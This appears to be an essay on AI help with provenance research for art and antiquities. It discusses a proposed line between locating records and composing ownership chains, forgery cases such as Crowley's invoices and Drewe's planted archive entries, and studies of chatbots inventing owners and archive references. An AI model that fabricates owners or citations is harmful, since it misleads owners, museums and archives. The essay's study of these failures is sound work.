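# AI help with the ownership histories of art and antiquities: research assistance and narrative composition

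## What an ownership history is, and the line proposed for AI help with it

The provenance of an artwork or antiquity is its ownership history, which covers who held it, when and where, and how it passed from one holder to the next. Museums publish it in their catalogues, auction houses print it with the lot, and insurers and customs officers may ask for it. (Archaeologists use the similar word "provenience" for the spot where an object came out of the ground.) Few private owners know how to research provenance, and some now ask AI assistants for help. That help can range from naming an archive to producing a finished list of past owners. One proposed rule for AI assistants sets a limit within that range.

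### What provenance is for

A provenance supports the owner's title, meaning the legal right to the object. RICS's *Setting the record straight on provenance*, an article for professional valuers, quotes the museum world's definition of valid title as an indisputable right of ownership "supported by full provenance of the item since discovery or production". Almost no old object would meet that definition if it were applied literally, so buyers accept less complete records, though the article warns that the market may treat a work without such information as unsaleable.

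Provenance can also be evidence of authenticity. A bronze listed in a 1790 probate inventory cannot be a fake cast in 1960, provided the entry describes the same bronze. The Getty's *Ownership/Collecting History*, part of a cataloguing guide for art collections, notes that an early or unbroken provenance may attest to authenticity and that an illustrious one may raise a work's value. Price has shaped how people write these histories. According to Rother, Koss and Mariani, who study how museums record provenance, sellers have used aristocratic names to give works a "pedigree" and have left out lesser-known owners, so gaps in a provenance may be deliberate.

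An antiquity's ownership history can also help show whether it was exported lawfully. The *Provenance Guide*, a research primer from the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR), notes that national ownership laws and international agreements on cultural property are rarely retroactive. An object that left its country a year before such a law took effect may be in a quite different legal position from one that left a year after, and a dated record of where each one was may be the only way to tell them apart.

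### Why most histories have gaps

A gap is a period for which nobody knows who held the object or how it passed from one known holder to the next. IFAR describes the ideal record as a documented sequence of names, dates, places and means of transfer from the artist to the present, and adds that such records are rare.

Most gaps in ownership histories have ordinary causes. CINOA's *Should Due Diligence Research Provide a Complete Historical Record?* lists receipts that nobody kept, archives lost or destroyed, gifts and inheritances, exports from before licences existed, and records that cover a whole collection without describing the pieces in it. CINOA is a confederation of art dealers, whose members sell objects with incomplete histories, so it has an interest in concluding that a gap alone should not arouse suspicion. But IFAR, which does not sell art, similarly says that a gap in the Nazi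 years does not necessarily mean the work was looted.

Gerstenblith (2019), in *Provenances*, is more concerned about gaps. A law professor, she studied antiquities that American museums had acquired with incomplete histories and then listed in a public registry. She found recurring weaknesses in their provenance information. She argues that a museum that accepts papers it cannot verify may be acquiring a recently looted object, and that looting deprives others of what they might have learned from the undisturbed site. The two positions are compatible, because a gap can be weak evidence about any single object even though a market that tolerates gaps makes looted objects easier to sell.

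Researchers fill gaps, when they can, by looking for clues in documents and on the object itself. The Getty's guide mentions old inventories, wills, letters, dealers' stockbooks, newspaper accounts, and labels or marks on the object. Researchers often infer a date of ownership from other facts, such as the years the owner was alive, and the guide insists that cataloguers clearly distinguish these dates from firmly documented ones.

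### How museums write it down

The written statement of this history, in a museum record, a sale catalogue or a declaration, is the provenance text. The American Alliance of Museums, the main professional body for museums in the United States, published a guide in 2001 that set out a convention for writing one. Krannert Art Museum, at the University of Illinois, reprints the Alliance's wording, and Blanton Museum of Art's *Provenance*, a set of cataloguing instructions from Texas, repeats it with small additions. The rules are short:

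- The writer lists the owners in chronological order, beginning with the earliest one known.
- Square brackets hold an owner's life dates, and parentheses mark dealers, auction houses and agents.
- "Possibly" or "probably" marks an uncertain fact, and a footnote explains the doubt.
- A semicolon means that the object passed directly from one owner to the next.
- A full stop means that no direct transfer took place, or that nobody knows of one.

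The last two rules put a good deal of weight on very little ink. Compare these two texts for an imaginary painting:

> Private collection, Vienna, by 1936; (dealer, Zurich), 1947; private collection, New York, 1951.

> Private collection, Vienna, by 1936. (Dealer, Zurich), 1947; private collection, New York, 1951.

In the upper text, the Zurich dealer got the painting directly from the Viennese collector. In the lower one, the full stop means that nobody knows where the painting was or who had it for some part of the eleven years that include the German annexation of Austria and all of the Second World War. A claimant's lawyer would want to know about that gap, and replacing the full stop with a semicolon, carelessly or otherwise, removes it from the record.

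A semicolon does not mean that the transfer was voluntary. One of the Getty's model entries traces a work that a patron in Pisa commissioned in 1426. A single full stop marks a gap of roughly three centuries, from the late sixteenth century to 1892, when the work was in Munich. Semicolons connect all the later transfers, so the recent part of the history is complete, and it includes the Nazis' seizure of the work from a Viennese family, its return to the heirs, and its sale to the museum in 1979.

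Writers also differ in how they punctuate and word ownership histories. *Teaching Provenance to AI*, by Mariani, Rother and Koss, which describes how to train software to extract data from provenance texts, stresses that the guidelines allow for variation and are not strict standards. The Blanton's worked example, a Greek amphora, opens with "likely" and "perhaps", although the rule quoted above it prescribes "possibly" or "probably". A reader therefore cannot be sure that the writer of an old record meant anything by a semicolon.

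### Documented, inferred and conjectured links

A link is one transfer in the history, from one holder to the next. Links differ in what stands behind them.

A **documented** link is one stated in a source. For example, a dealer's signed receipt documents a sale if it names the buyer and describes the object well enough to identify it.

An **inferred** link is one that somebody has worked out from sources that do not state it. Suppose a collector who is known to have owned a statue leaves the contents of a house to a daughter, and ten years later she lends the statue to an exhibition. No document records that she inherited it, but that is a sensible conclusion based on evidence about that particular statue.

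A **conjectured** link is one proposed without evidence specific to the object. If the only reason to name a particular London dealer is that he sold many statues of the same type in the right decade, the link is conjectured, however plausible it is.

The museum convention does not separate the last two very well. "Probably" can appear before both the daughter's name and the dealer's, and only the footnote shows that one is based on a will and a loan record and the other on a hunch. If someone copies the text without its notes, readers can no longer tell which is which.

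### The 1970 threshold

The most important date for antiquities is 17 November 1970, when UNESCO adopted its convention against the illicit import, export and transfer of cultural property. Museums have since used that date as a dividing line. Under the Association of Art Museum Directors (AAMD) *Guidelines on the Acquisition of Archaeological Material and Ancient Art* (2013), written for its North American members, a museum normally should not acquire an ancient object unless research substantiates either that the object was outside its country of probable modern discovery before that date or that it left legally afterwards. AAMD introduced this test in 2008. Its earlier rules had let museums acquire objects with as little as ten years of provenance.

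If the documentation is incomplete, a museum may still make an "informed judgment" that the object meets the test, or weigh its exhibitions, publications and previous owners. There is also an exception for gifts promised before June 2008. A museum that uses an exception must post the object and its reasons in a public registry, which Gerstenblith studied. The American Alliance of Museums' *Archaeological Material and Ancient Art* recommends that museums require documentation for the same date, and also accepts "substantial but not full" documentation if the museum explains its decision. Both texts apparently allow a museum to rely on an inferred link, but it is hard to see how either could allow a conjectured one.

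The threshold is a museum practice, stricter in places than the law, and it does not settle who owns an object. A statue smuggled abroad in 1965 passes the date test, but the museum must still investigate its title and export.

It also applies only to things that count as ancient, and museums disagree about where antiquity ends. AAMD's *Definition of "In Antiquity"* reports that when the directors' association asked museums about South Asia, three put the line at 320 CE, three at around 500 or in the late sixth century, and one at the Muslim invasions of the twelfth century. Only one of the seven would therefore count a tenth-century bronze as ancient.

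### Laundering and hallucination

Buyers, sellers and museums are supposed to carry out due diligence before a transaction. *Illicit antiquities* (2007) describes this as the checks one can reasonably expect of someone investigating an object's pedigree, including checks of the seller's character, the price and the registers of stolen works. It adds that even due diligence cannot guarantee a piece, since "documents can always be forged".

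Provenance laundering means giving an object a false or unsupported history to get it past those checks and accepted by buyers, museums, insurers or officials. False histories are common in fraud cases, but unsupported ones also count as laundering. For example, a launderer may name a real collector who bought similar things, even though nothing connects that collector to the object.

A language model can produce the same sort of history without anyone intending fraud. Hallucination here means a statement or reference that a model produces with no source behind it. Researchers usually define the term a little more widely. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) includes any fluent content that is factually wrong or that external evidence does not support. For provenance, the missing source is the main problem, because an invented owner would still be unsupported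 even if the name happened to be right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to training and testing that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer scores nothing. A model can easily fill a gap in an ownership history with such a guess. The conventional format makes the guess look respectable, because a made-up owner with life dates in brackets looks the same as a real one. The problem persists in newer systems, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, still describes models making incorrect statements in a highly confident tone.

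Both things seem to be happening in the art trade already. ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (2025), relaying a *Financial Times* report, cites insurance brokers at Marsh who say that fraudsters use chatbots to forge invoices and certificates. In other cases, nobody was dishonest, but a model had hallucinated references to a work and the owner believed them. These are the brokers' impressions, without a count of cases.

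### The proposed line

The rule in question separates research assistance from the composition of a narrative. It treats three kinds of help as low risk:

- locating archives and records that may hold information about an object;
- reading auction records, including their abbreviations and descriptions;
- organising facts that the user already has.

The reason given is that this help leads the user to existing evidence or organizes it. It adds no owner or transfer to the history.

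Three other kinds of help count as risky under the rule:

- drafting a chain of owners;
- suggesting likely previous holders;
- reconciling documents that disagree with one another.

The reason for the line is that the assistant's output can become part of the ownership history and give a stolen, looted or forged object a false past. The rule depends on the task, not on whether the user is honest, which an assistant usually cannot know. Where the line should fall is open to argument, and the six kinds of help look rather different when applied to an actual set of papers.

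### The example file

The bundle that follows is invented, as are the object and the family. A user owns a South Asian bronze figure, 24 cm high, and has four papers:

- (a) an undated note in a grandmother's hand: "bought in London before the war";
- (b) a page from a 1968 London sale catalogue, with lot 112, "a bronze figure of a deity, 9½ in.";
- (c) a 1974 invoice to the user's grandfather, giving a height of 22 cm;
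- (d) an insurance list from 2003.

Suppose the user offers the figure to a museum that considers it old enough for the 1970 threshold to apply. Whether the figure meets the threshold depends on how one reads the first three papers.

The catalogue page looks the most promising. The height it gives, nine and a half inches, is 24.1 cm, which fits the figure. If lot 112 is this figure, it was in a London saleroom two years before the cutoff date, and it passes. But many bronze figures of deities are about that height.

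The grandmother's note would be even stronger evidence if she meant this figure and the war that began in 1939, because the figure would then have left South Asia some thirty years before the threshold. But she did not name the object, the buyer or the year, and her note is hard to reconcile with the invoice, since a family that already owned the bronze in the 1930s had no obvious need to buy it in 1974. She may have been repeating what a seller told the family about an earlier owner's purchase, or thinking of another object.

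The height on the invoice is 2 cm less than the figure's. The seller may have measured the figure without its base, measured badly, or sold the grandfather a different bronze. If the invoice belongs to this figure but papers (a) and (b) do not, the earliest record of the figure dates from more than three years after the threshold, and the museum would have to ask for evidence of legal export, which the user does not have. The insurance list does not help, because it dates from 2003, more than thirty years after the threshold.

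## How false ownership histories have been made

One of the papers in the example file is a 1974 invoice made out to the user's grandfather. In October 2022 a man from Gloucestershire offered Sotheby's in London some ancient-looking figures with forged paperwork much like it. His case shows quite clearly what a false history consists of, because it ended in a guilty plea and the forgery was fairly simple.

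### A grandfather's invoices

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Fraudster sentenced after investigation by Met's Art and Antiques Unit*, the man, Andrew Crowley, asked the auction house to sell three stone figures, each about 30 cm tall. He presented them as Bronze Age work from the Cyclades, a group of Greek islands, and said he had inherited them from a grandfather who had made his fortune in the United States and retired to England. Invoices dated 1976 appeared to show the grandfather buying them from an antiques dealer. *Man jailed as Sotheby's due diligence foils antiquities fraud* (Pryor, 2026) also reports a fourth object, a "stargazer" statuette supposedly from Anatolia.

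The dealer named on the invoices was a real person. Pryor identifies him as Kenneth John Hewett, a London specialist in antiquities and ethnographic art who had worked with Sotheby's in the 1950s and 1960s, so his name was probably respected there. But the sale was invented. Nobody knew the grandfather as a collector of antiquities, and *The Art Newspaper*, which published Pryor's article, found no John Crowley registered in 1976 at the London address on the invoice.

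Specialists at Sotheby's noticed inconsistencies in the figures and suspected the documents. The firm's lawyers went to the police. Forensic scientists established that a modern printer had produced the invoices. Detectives then traced the designer of the typeface used in them and, with the FBI's help, obtained a statement that the typeface was not in use until 2001. They arrested Crowley outside Sotheby's in July 2023.

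He pleaded guilty in February 2026 to fraud by false representation, and on 22 May a judge at Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to two years' imprisonment, suspended for two years. Pryor's headline describes him as jailed, but the police and HuffPost Greece's *Sotheby's*, a court report drawn from the *Guardian*, describe a suspended sentence. He was also given 200 hours of unpaid work, which fits a suspended sentence better than prison. The police say the figures could have fetched up to £500,000, while HuffPost Greece gives the prosecution's estimate as about £680,000. The judge settled on £340,000 because the valuation depended on so many hypotheticals.

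According to HuffPost Greece, the court accepted that Crowley had inherited the figures from his grandfather and had never thought them imitations, and the judge found that the dishonesty lay entirely in the accompanying documents. The police believe the figures are modern replicas, and Pryor reports that the defence offered no evidence to the contrary. Crowley seems to have lacked a purchase record for figures he sincerely believed in, and to have supplied a false one. If an AI assistant had asked him whether he believed the figures were ancient, he could truthfully have said yes.

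A genuine 1976 invoice would have documented only one link, from Hewett to the grandfather, and left everything before it unknown. Paper (c) in the example file does the same for the bronze. An assistant that saw only typed transcriptions of the two invoices would have almost no way to tell the genuine one from the forged one.

### Drewe and the archives

Crowley prepared papers for a buyer to read. John Drewe also tampered with the places where a careful buyer would go to check.

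*When a Piece of Paper Is Worth Millions*, in the Journal of Cultural Heritage Crime, dates Drewe's sales of forgeries to between 1987 and 1996. John Myatt, a struggling painter, had made them in the manner of Ben Nicholson, Alberto Giacometti and other modern artists. Drewe got into the archives by posing as a collector and giving money. According to the prosecutor's opening speech, reported in The Art Newspaper (1998), a £20,000 donation to the Tate Gallery helped him gain access to its records. He planted forged documents in artists' archives there and at the Institute of Contemporary Arts. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* recounts that at the National Art Library, which belongs to the Victoria and Albert Museum, he swapped old exhibition catalogues for forged ones that listed Myatt's paintings.

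Suppose a dealer in those years had doubts about a Nicholson and sensibly went to one of these libraries to look for the picture in a catalogue from the time. The dealer would have found it listed and left reassured. The research method was sound, but Drewe had written the entry. Under the definitions used for the example file, this link would count as documented because a source stated it, even though it was false.

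Drewe also invented people. The Journal of Cultural Heritage Crime describes an owner called "Len Martin", whom he created for a Giacometti and supported with a solicitor's letter assembled by cut and paste. It also describes a fictitious company, Art Research Associates, where Drewe posed as the archivist and vouched for the works he was selling. According to The Independent's *Forger 'fooled art galleries for 10 years'*, the prosecution argued that he used elaborate stories to get unknowing acquaintances to sell the paintings for him, so several of the people who passed on the false histories believed them.

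Checking an archive could still expose a forgery. According to The Independent, the police investigation seems to have begun with a dealer who had paid £18,000 for a Nicholson watercolour without records, checked its history at the Tate and found that it was a forgery. The alterations to the Tate's Nicholson papers were discovered afterwards. Other accounts credit different clues with exposing Drewe.

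In February 1999, after a five-month trial in which he conducted his own defence, Drewe received a six-year sentence. Myatt, who had confessed and become a prosecution witness, got one year, and a court cleared a third man of conspiracy. Detectives believed that Drewe had made at least £1 million, according to The Art Newspaper. Its article *The Modernist fakes mountain* (1999) estimated that nearly 200 of the paintings might still be on the market. The newspaper's reporters had tracked down 40 of these. Houghton, then head of the Tate's library and archive, warned in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* that Drewe had also potentially contaminated the collections of several London libraries. Researchers who use those collections now, with or without an AI assistant, depend on library staff having found everything he left there.

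### A real coffin with a false licence

Crowley and Drewe both offered objects that were probably or certainly fake. The gilded coffin of Nedjemankh, an Egyptian priest, is genuine, and its false history concealed a theft.

The Metropolitan Museum of Art bought an ancient gold coffin in July 2017. When it announced the coffin's return, the museum said it had received a false ownership history, fraudulent statements and fake documents, including a forged Egyptian export licence dated 1971 (Metropolitan Museum of Art, 2019). Thieves had taken the coffin from Egypt's Minya region in October 2011, after the Egyptian revolution. Smugglers then took it through the United Arab Emirates to Germany, where it was restored, and on to France, where it was sold to the museum, according to *Ancient gold coffin repatriated to Egypt in New York ceremony* by ICE, the American agency that worked on the case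 with the Manhattan District Attorney. ICE valued the coffin at about $4 million. New York prosecutors said that a dealer had given the forged documents to unsuspecting museum officials, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Sends Stolen Ancient Gold Coffin Back to Egypt*.

The licence mattered because it seemed to supply the evidence of legal export that the 1970 threshold calls for. The museum said it vetted all its acquisitions of ancient art in line with the museum directors' guidelines. If so, it confirmed that the papers met the test without establishing that they were authentic.

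After the purchase, the museum published the false history. ArtfixDaily's *The Met Returns $4 Million Egyptian Sarcophagus* (2019) quotes the museum's statement that the coffin was "officially exported from Egypt in 1971" and had since been in a private collection. The phrase "private collection" identified no owner for those 46 years, and the coffin was still in the ground for the first forty. An exhibition built around the coffin opened in July 2018 and drew 448,096 visitors before the museum took the coffin off view in February 2019.

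Anyone who looked up the coffin's history in those months would have found a respected museum's account, with a date and a lawful export. An AI assistant could have quoted the museum accurately and still passed on a falsehood. Much of the value of laundering to a thief is that once a reputable institution has accepted a false history, other people can cite the institution without ever seeing the forged paper.

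### What museums accept without forgery

A false history does not always need to be as complete as the coffin's. Many museums have used the registry that Gerstenblith studied to post antiquities with incomplete papers, according to the Center for Art Law's *Will the AAMD's Newly Updated Guidelines Lead to Substantial Change*.

She used the entries to analyse how far the museums depart from the threshold and, perhaps more significantly in her view, to examine the quality of the provenance information they had relied on. She sees the recurring weaknesses as symptoms of a wider problem of method, in which museums claim a documented provenance without adequate standards of evidence.

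Gerstenblith's subtitle divides provenances into "real, fake, and questionable", and a registry of this kind is best suited to finding the questionable ones. Museums post objects there because they admit that the evidence falls short. The owner of a coffin with a convincing forged licence from 1971 would have no reason to list it, because the coffin appears to pass the test. The study is therefore poor evidence of how common forgery is, and Gerstenblith does not present it as a count of frauds. It is much better evidence of how little support for an ownership history some museums have accepted. Where buyers accept histories that nobody can verify, a seller can invent one without an elaborate forgery.

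Suppose a museum received the example file with a covering letter stating that the grandmother's family bought the bronze in London in the 1930s and that it was lot 112 in 1968. All four papers in the file are genuine, but the letter would present two possibilities as facts. The museum might accept them even though nobody had forged anything.

### Forged with a chatbot, or believed from one

In December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on forged and hallucinated paperwork in the art trade, drawing on interviews with people who handle such papers. Wilkins relays several of these interviews in *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art*.

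Forgers now use AI for work they used to do without it. Drewe, for example, had to invent a research company and appoint himself its archivist. More recently, an insurance adjuster received dozens of certificates supporting a claim for the loss of a large collection of paintings. The certificates seemed convincing, but their metadata, the hidden information stored with a digital file, led the adjuster to conclude that the whole collection was fake. According to ArtDependence, Harry Smith of the valuation firm Gurr Johns told a newspaper that a fraudster no longer has to invent a professor to act as the expert, because AI can do it.

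In other cases the owner has been fooled too. Some collectors used AI to search reference databases for the provenance of their works, and the model hallucinated the results. An analyst at the art research firm Flynn & Giovani explained that a chatbot "has to come up with an answer" and will guess if the user gives it enough information. The analyst also called the technology "quite conniving", which seems the wrong word because it implies an intent to deceive, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training that rewards guessing is enough to produce these answers.

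An owner who gives the model "enough information" also gives it more to build a plausible guess from. Suppose the user of the example file enters the height of the bronze, the 1968 lot and the 1974 invoice, and asks who had the figure in between. The model may well name a real London dealer who sold South Asian bronzes at the time, and might add a gallery address and a date of purchase. Believing that the assistant found this somewhere, the user copies it into a letter to the museum, which then contains an invented link even though nobody meant to lie.

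Under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by false representation only if they act dishonestly, and a statement counts as false if the person making it knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. Crowley admitted that offence. An owner who wholly believed the chatbot would not be guilty of it, but one who had doubts and sent the letter anyway might be. A false letter is equally dangerous to the museum whether or not its author believes it, and a sincere author's letter may be harder to catch because they will answer questions about it with a clear conscience.

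All of this is testimony from brokers, adjusters and other specialists who see suspicious papers because their job includes looking for them. Some of them also sell the checks that a worried owner might buy. Wilkins relays that only some of the AI use was intentional, but doesn't say how much. The nearest thing to a case is the adjuster's claim file, for which no name or court is given. Grace Best-Devereux, who adjusts claims at the firm Sedgwick, said she might soon be unable to tell by looking at a document that its text is wrong. Her job makes this worry credible, but it isn't a measurement.

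People also did not need AI to make the false histories in the three cases with named objects and official findings. Drewe worked in the 1980s and 1990s, and the museum bought the coffin in 2017. Crowley first contacted Sotheby's in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots may make false histories quicker to produce, and they can mislead an honest owner in a way that a typewriter could not.

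### Which ingredients the line would have withheld

A false history can contain researched facts, invented links and forged papers, in proportions that vary a good deal.

| Case | Researched facts | Invented links | Forged papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | Hewett was a London antiquities dealer | Hewett's sale to the grandfather in 1976 | Invoices |
| Drewe | Which libraries and archives buyers consulted | Past owners such as "Len Martin" | Letters, archive documents and exhibition catalogues |
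| Coffin of Nedjemankh | None reported | Lawful export in 1971, then a private collection | Egyptian export licence, among others |
| Owners who believed a chatbot | Whatever the owner already knew | Whatever the model made up | None |

Under the proposed line, an assistant can help with nearly everything in the column of researched facts, which seems right even though fraudsters use such facts. Pryor notes that Shaun Greenhalgh, an English forger imprisoned in 2007, often researched his false provenances deeply. The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi said his paintings came from his wife's grandfather, who had supposedly bought them from Alfred Flechtheim, a real dealer whose collection had been dispersed. Other sellers have attached an object to a real lot in an old auction catalogue. But an heir with a genuine invoice from Hewett would also need to know who Hewett was, and refusing to tell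 her would protect nobody.

The rule is meant to stop invented links. If Crowley had asked an assistant which dealer might have sold his grandfather the figures, or asked it to write up the sale as a chain of owners, the rule would have classed the request as risky. A refusal probably would not have delayed him for long, because the fraudsters in these cases had plenty of stories. The story behind the fakes at the Knoedler gallery in New York changed over the years. In another affair, somebody invented a collector named James Brennerman and credited him with owning 748 works by Jackson Pollock. IFAR could find no evidence that he had ever lived. Withholding a suggestion makes more difference to an honest owner, who might otherwise mistake a guess for a finding.

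Forged papers fall on neither side of the line between research assistance and narrative composition. Making a 1976 invoice in a dead dealer's name is forgery rather than drafting a chain of owners or reconciling documents, and an assistant should refuse it for the same reason that it should refuse to forge a bank statement. Other rules therefore have to cover forged papers, which Crowley's conviction depended on and which helped deceive the Metropolitan Museum. The line also does not exclude existing forgeries, because someone with a false invoice can present it as a fact they already have and ask for help organising the file, which counts as low risk.

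The rule should best protect the owners who believed a chatbot, since their false histories contained only an invented link, but whether it does depends on how they asked. "Who probably owned this?" is a request for likely previous holders, and the rule would withhold the answer. The collectors in the *Financial Times* report instead wanted the AI to search reference databases, which the rule treats as a low-risk request to locate records. The model could give the same invented owner in reply to either request, and might add an invented archive reference in reply to the second.

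## Locating archives and records

Asking a chatbot where to look for evidence carries risk, even though it seems the safest request on the proposed rule's list. The collectors whose chatbots hallucinated search results had asked for roughly that, and some of those results went on to insurers. Locating a record takes several steps, and a language model that is good at naming an archive can still be bad at naming anything inside it.

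Suppose the owner of the example file wants to know more about the 1968 sale. A librarian would start with a list of places that might hold evidence, such as the auction house's archive or a library that collects sale catalogues. The next step is to find a reference that identifies a single item in one of those places by a shelf mark, a catalogue number, or a box, folder and page. Somebody then has to read the item, and only reading it can add a documented link to the bronze's history.

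A model can usually suggest sensible places to look for records, because thousands of the books and web pages it was trained on describe what auction houses and art libraries keep. A wrong suggestion may waste an afternoon of the owner's time. An archival reference, however, may appear in one catalogue entry and nowhere else, and a model that never saw that entry can still produce a false one with the right number of digits.

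### A real archive and an imaginary record

American Ancestors' *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogical Research* describes a patron who asked ChatGPT for the marriage record of two people in Boston in the late 1700s. The chatbot gave a date for the wedding and said the record could be found on two genealogy websites and at the Massachusetts State Archives. All three were reasonable places to look for a Boston marriage of that period.

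In the summer of 2025 the patron asked the organisation's research staff to locate the record. They searched both websites by name and found nothing. They then checked the exact pages of the city record books that ChatGPT had specified, and the marriage was not there either. The staff concluded that the chatbot had made the record up. Their search showed only that the record was not where ChatGPT said it was, and the couple may well have married somewhere. But anyone who copied the date into a family tree could have cited three respectable sources, none of which supported it.

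Archives now receive requests for records invented by chatbots often enough to put up warnings. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose research archives are heavily used, warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents, and may refer to platforms that never existed. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, both of which sound like things the Red Cross might run.

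The ICRC also warns that these tools "always produce an answer" and cannot indicate that no information exists. That is too strong, since models sometimes decline to answer, but it is a sensible assumption about a reference that comes without a source. The ICRC adds in its notice that a missing document does not mean the organization is withholding it. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or an AI may have hallucinated it. Families in disputes over looted art have sometimes had good reason to suspect concealment, so an invented reference could do harm by making an honest archive look evasive.

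The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email, Vergano reports. Only some of those questions contain hallucinated citations, so the figure gives some idea of the staff's workload but doesn't measure how often chatbots invent sources. Sarah Falls, who heads researcher engagement there, says it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A published article normally appears in many catalogues, so its absence from all of them suggests that it doesn't exist, whereas a letter may sit in one box that nobody has listed. The library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and it will probably limit the time its staff spend on checking.

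Provenance research depends heavily on unique records of this kind. An invented reference also does more damage to an ownership history than an invented name alone. If an owner's letter to a museum mentions "a London dealer, about 1950", the curator will probably ask how the owner knows. If the letter adds "stock book 3, page 41", the conjecture looks documented, and a curator who does not send for the stock book may record it as documented.

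### How often models invent references

Most of the available measurements of hallucinated references concern academic papers, which are easier to check than archival records because public databases list them. A language model working from memory cannot consult those databases. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite* that it instead combines elements that tend to occur together in a field, such as real authors' names, a plausible title and a prestigious journal. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that between 14% and 95% were hallucinated, depending on the model.

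*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) ran a similar test on ten models, mostly smaller ones, and looked for each reference in three scholarly databases. Between 11% and 57% were missing. The models probably invented slightly fewer than that, because a web check of 75 missing references found that 8 were real.

Naser also put the same topics to the models without asking for references. None of the 3,030 answers contained one, although he used a stricter test here for what counted as a reference. The request for a citation therefore seems to trigger the invention. An owner who asks what kinds of archive might cover a London sale runs less risk of getting an invented reference than one who asks for the archive reference.

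Whether a model guesses also depends on how obscure the subject is. In a small experiment, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models about little-known artworks shown in local galleries and about artworks that did not exist. The models were more likely to decline questions about the fictitious works and tended to guess about the obscure real ones. The researchers suspect that a real but obscure item appears in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. The 1968 sale probably carries the same risk, because a model may have read a fair amount about London salerooms and dealers of the period without having seen this catalogue.

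Access to a search engine helps a good deal. Fan and colleagues asked two leading models from late 2025 to answer research questions and cite sources, then checked whether each cited work existed as described and supported the claim.

| Model | Faulty reference, without search | Faulty reference, with search | Claim not supported by source, without search | Claim not supported by source, with search |
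|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

When the models could search, the works they cited nearly always existed but often did not support what the models said about them. The researchers attributed this partly to the models' inability to open PDF files directly from the links they found, which suggests they may also struggle with archives, where many digitised records are scans. These errors are harder to catch than made-up references. A librarian who receives a reference to a real 1968 catalogue will confirm that the catalogue exists, and the owner may take that as confirmation of everything the model said about it.

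In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a higher rate of these addresses as a group than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). Most of that difference came from Google's agent, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's rate was 3.5%.

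Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that checks whether a web address works. When three models used it to correct their own answers, the share of broken links fell below 1%. The program cannot check whether the linked page supports the model's claim.

Developers have since released stronger models than most of those tested. Fan and colleagues found that more capable models hallucinated less, so today's rates may well be lower. But in Naser's figures, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5, so a new release may not be an improvement.

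Users can't be relied on to catch the errors either. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references in scientific papers, gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Those came from researchers, whose work includes checking references. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. There is little reason to expect an owner who has never used an archive to do better.

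### Searching a real database

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an assistant can answer from documents rather than from memory. Software first searches a collection of documents, and the language model then writes its answer from the results. This makes the model less likely to invent a record, though it can still misread one.

*Retrieval-augmented generation for natural language art provenance searches* (Henrickson, Atwell and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for provenance research built at the University of Leeds. The prototype uses part of the Getty Provenance Index, a large database of art-market records. That part covers German-language auctions of the early twentieth century, and researchers use it to trace art that the Nazis looted. It is hard to search by keyword because cataloguers abbreviated freely. Canvas may appear as "Lwd." or "Leinw.", for example, and a search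 for one will miss the other.

The prototype works like this:

1. The software adds the artist, auction house, sale date and other details to the text of each lot, and keeps a link to the scanned catalogue.
2. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. It converts the user's question in the same way, and the software fetches the 100 records whose numbers are closest.
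4. A language model, GPT-4o, receives those records with the question, picks out the relevant ones and summarises them, with links to the scans.

The first test used 10,000 records and 20 questions. For each question, the researchers wrote a conventional database query to determine which records the search should return. On average, the search found 85.2% of the expected records when the question named something definite, such as an artist or a type of object, and 64.3% when the question was vague. The second figure is rough because a keyword query cannot really define the right answer to a vague question.

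A second test, with 100,000 records and 100 questions, added filters and a model that re-sorted the results. Filtering by auction house or object type made the results more relevant but excluded some records that belonged in the answer.

The prototype sometimes found records that a keyword search could not. When asked in English for charcoal drawings by Max Liebermann, it returned German entries that mentioned charcoal only in the middle of a long description. It was less good at excluding the wrong kinds of object. A request for a drawing attributed to a fifteenth-century Italian artist returned a painting, and a request for Venetian scenes that were not paintings returned an oil on cardboard. These errors are fairly harmless because the records are genuine and the user can follow the link to see that the object is the wrong kind.

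The researchers also asked about things that could not be in the data, including Damien Hirst's sharks and a balloon dog by Jeff Koons, and the prototype correctly returned nothing. That is encouraging, but the first test had only three such questions, and they were easy. A similarity search always finds a nearest match, so the prototype returns nothing only if the language model rejects every record it receives. A request for a bronze deity about 24 cm high would be much harder if the database were full of bronze deities but did not contain the right one.

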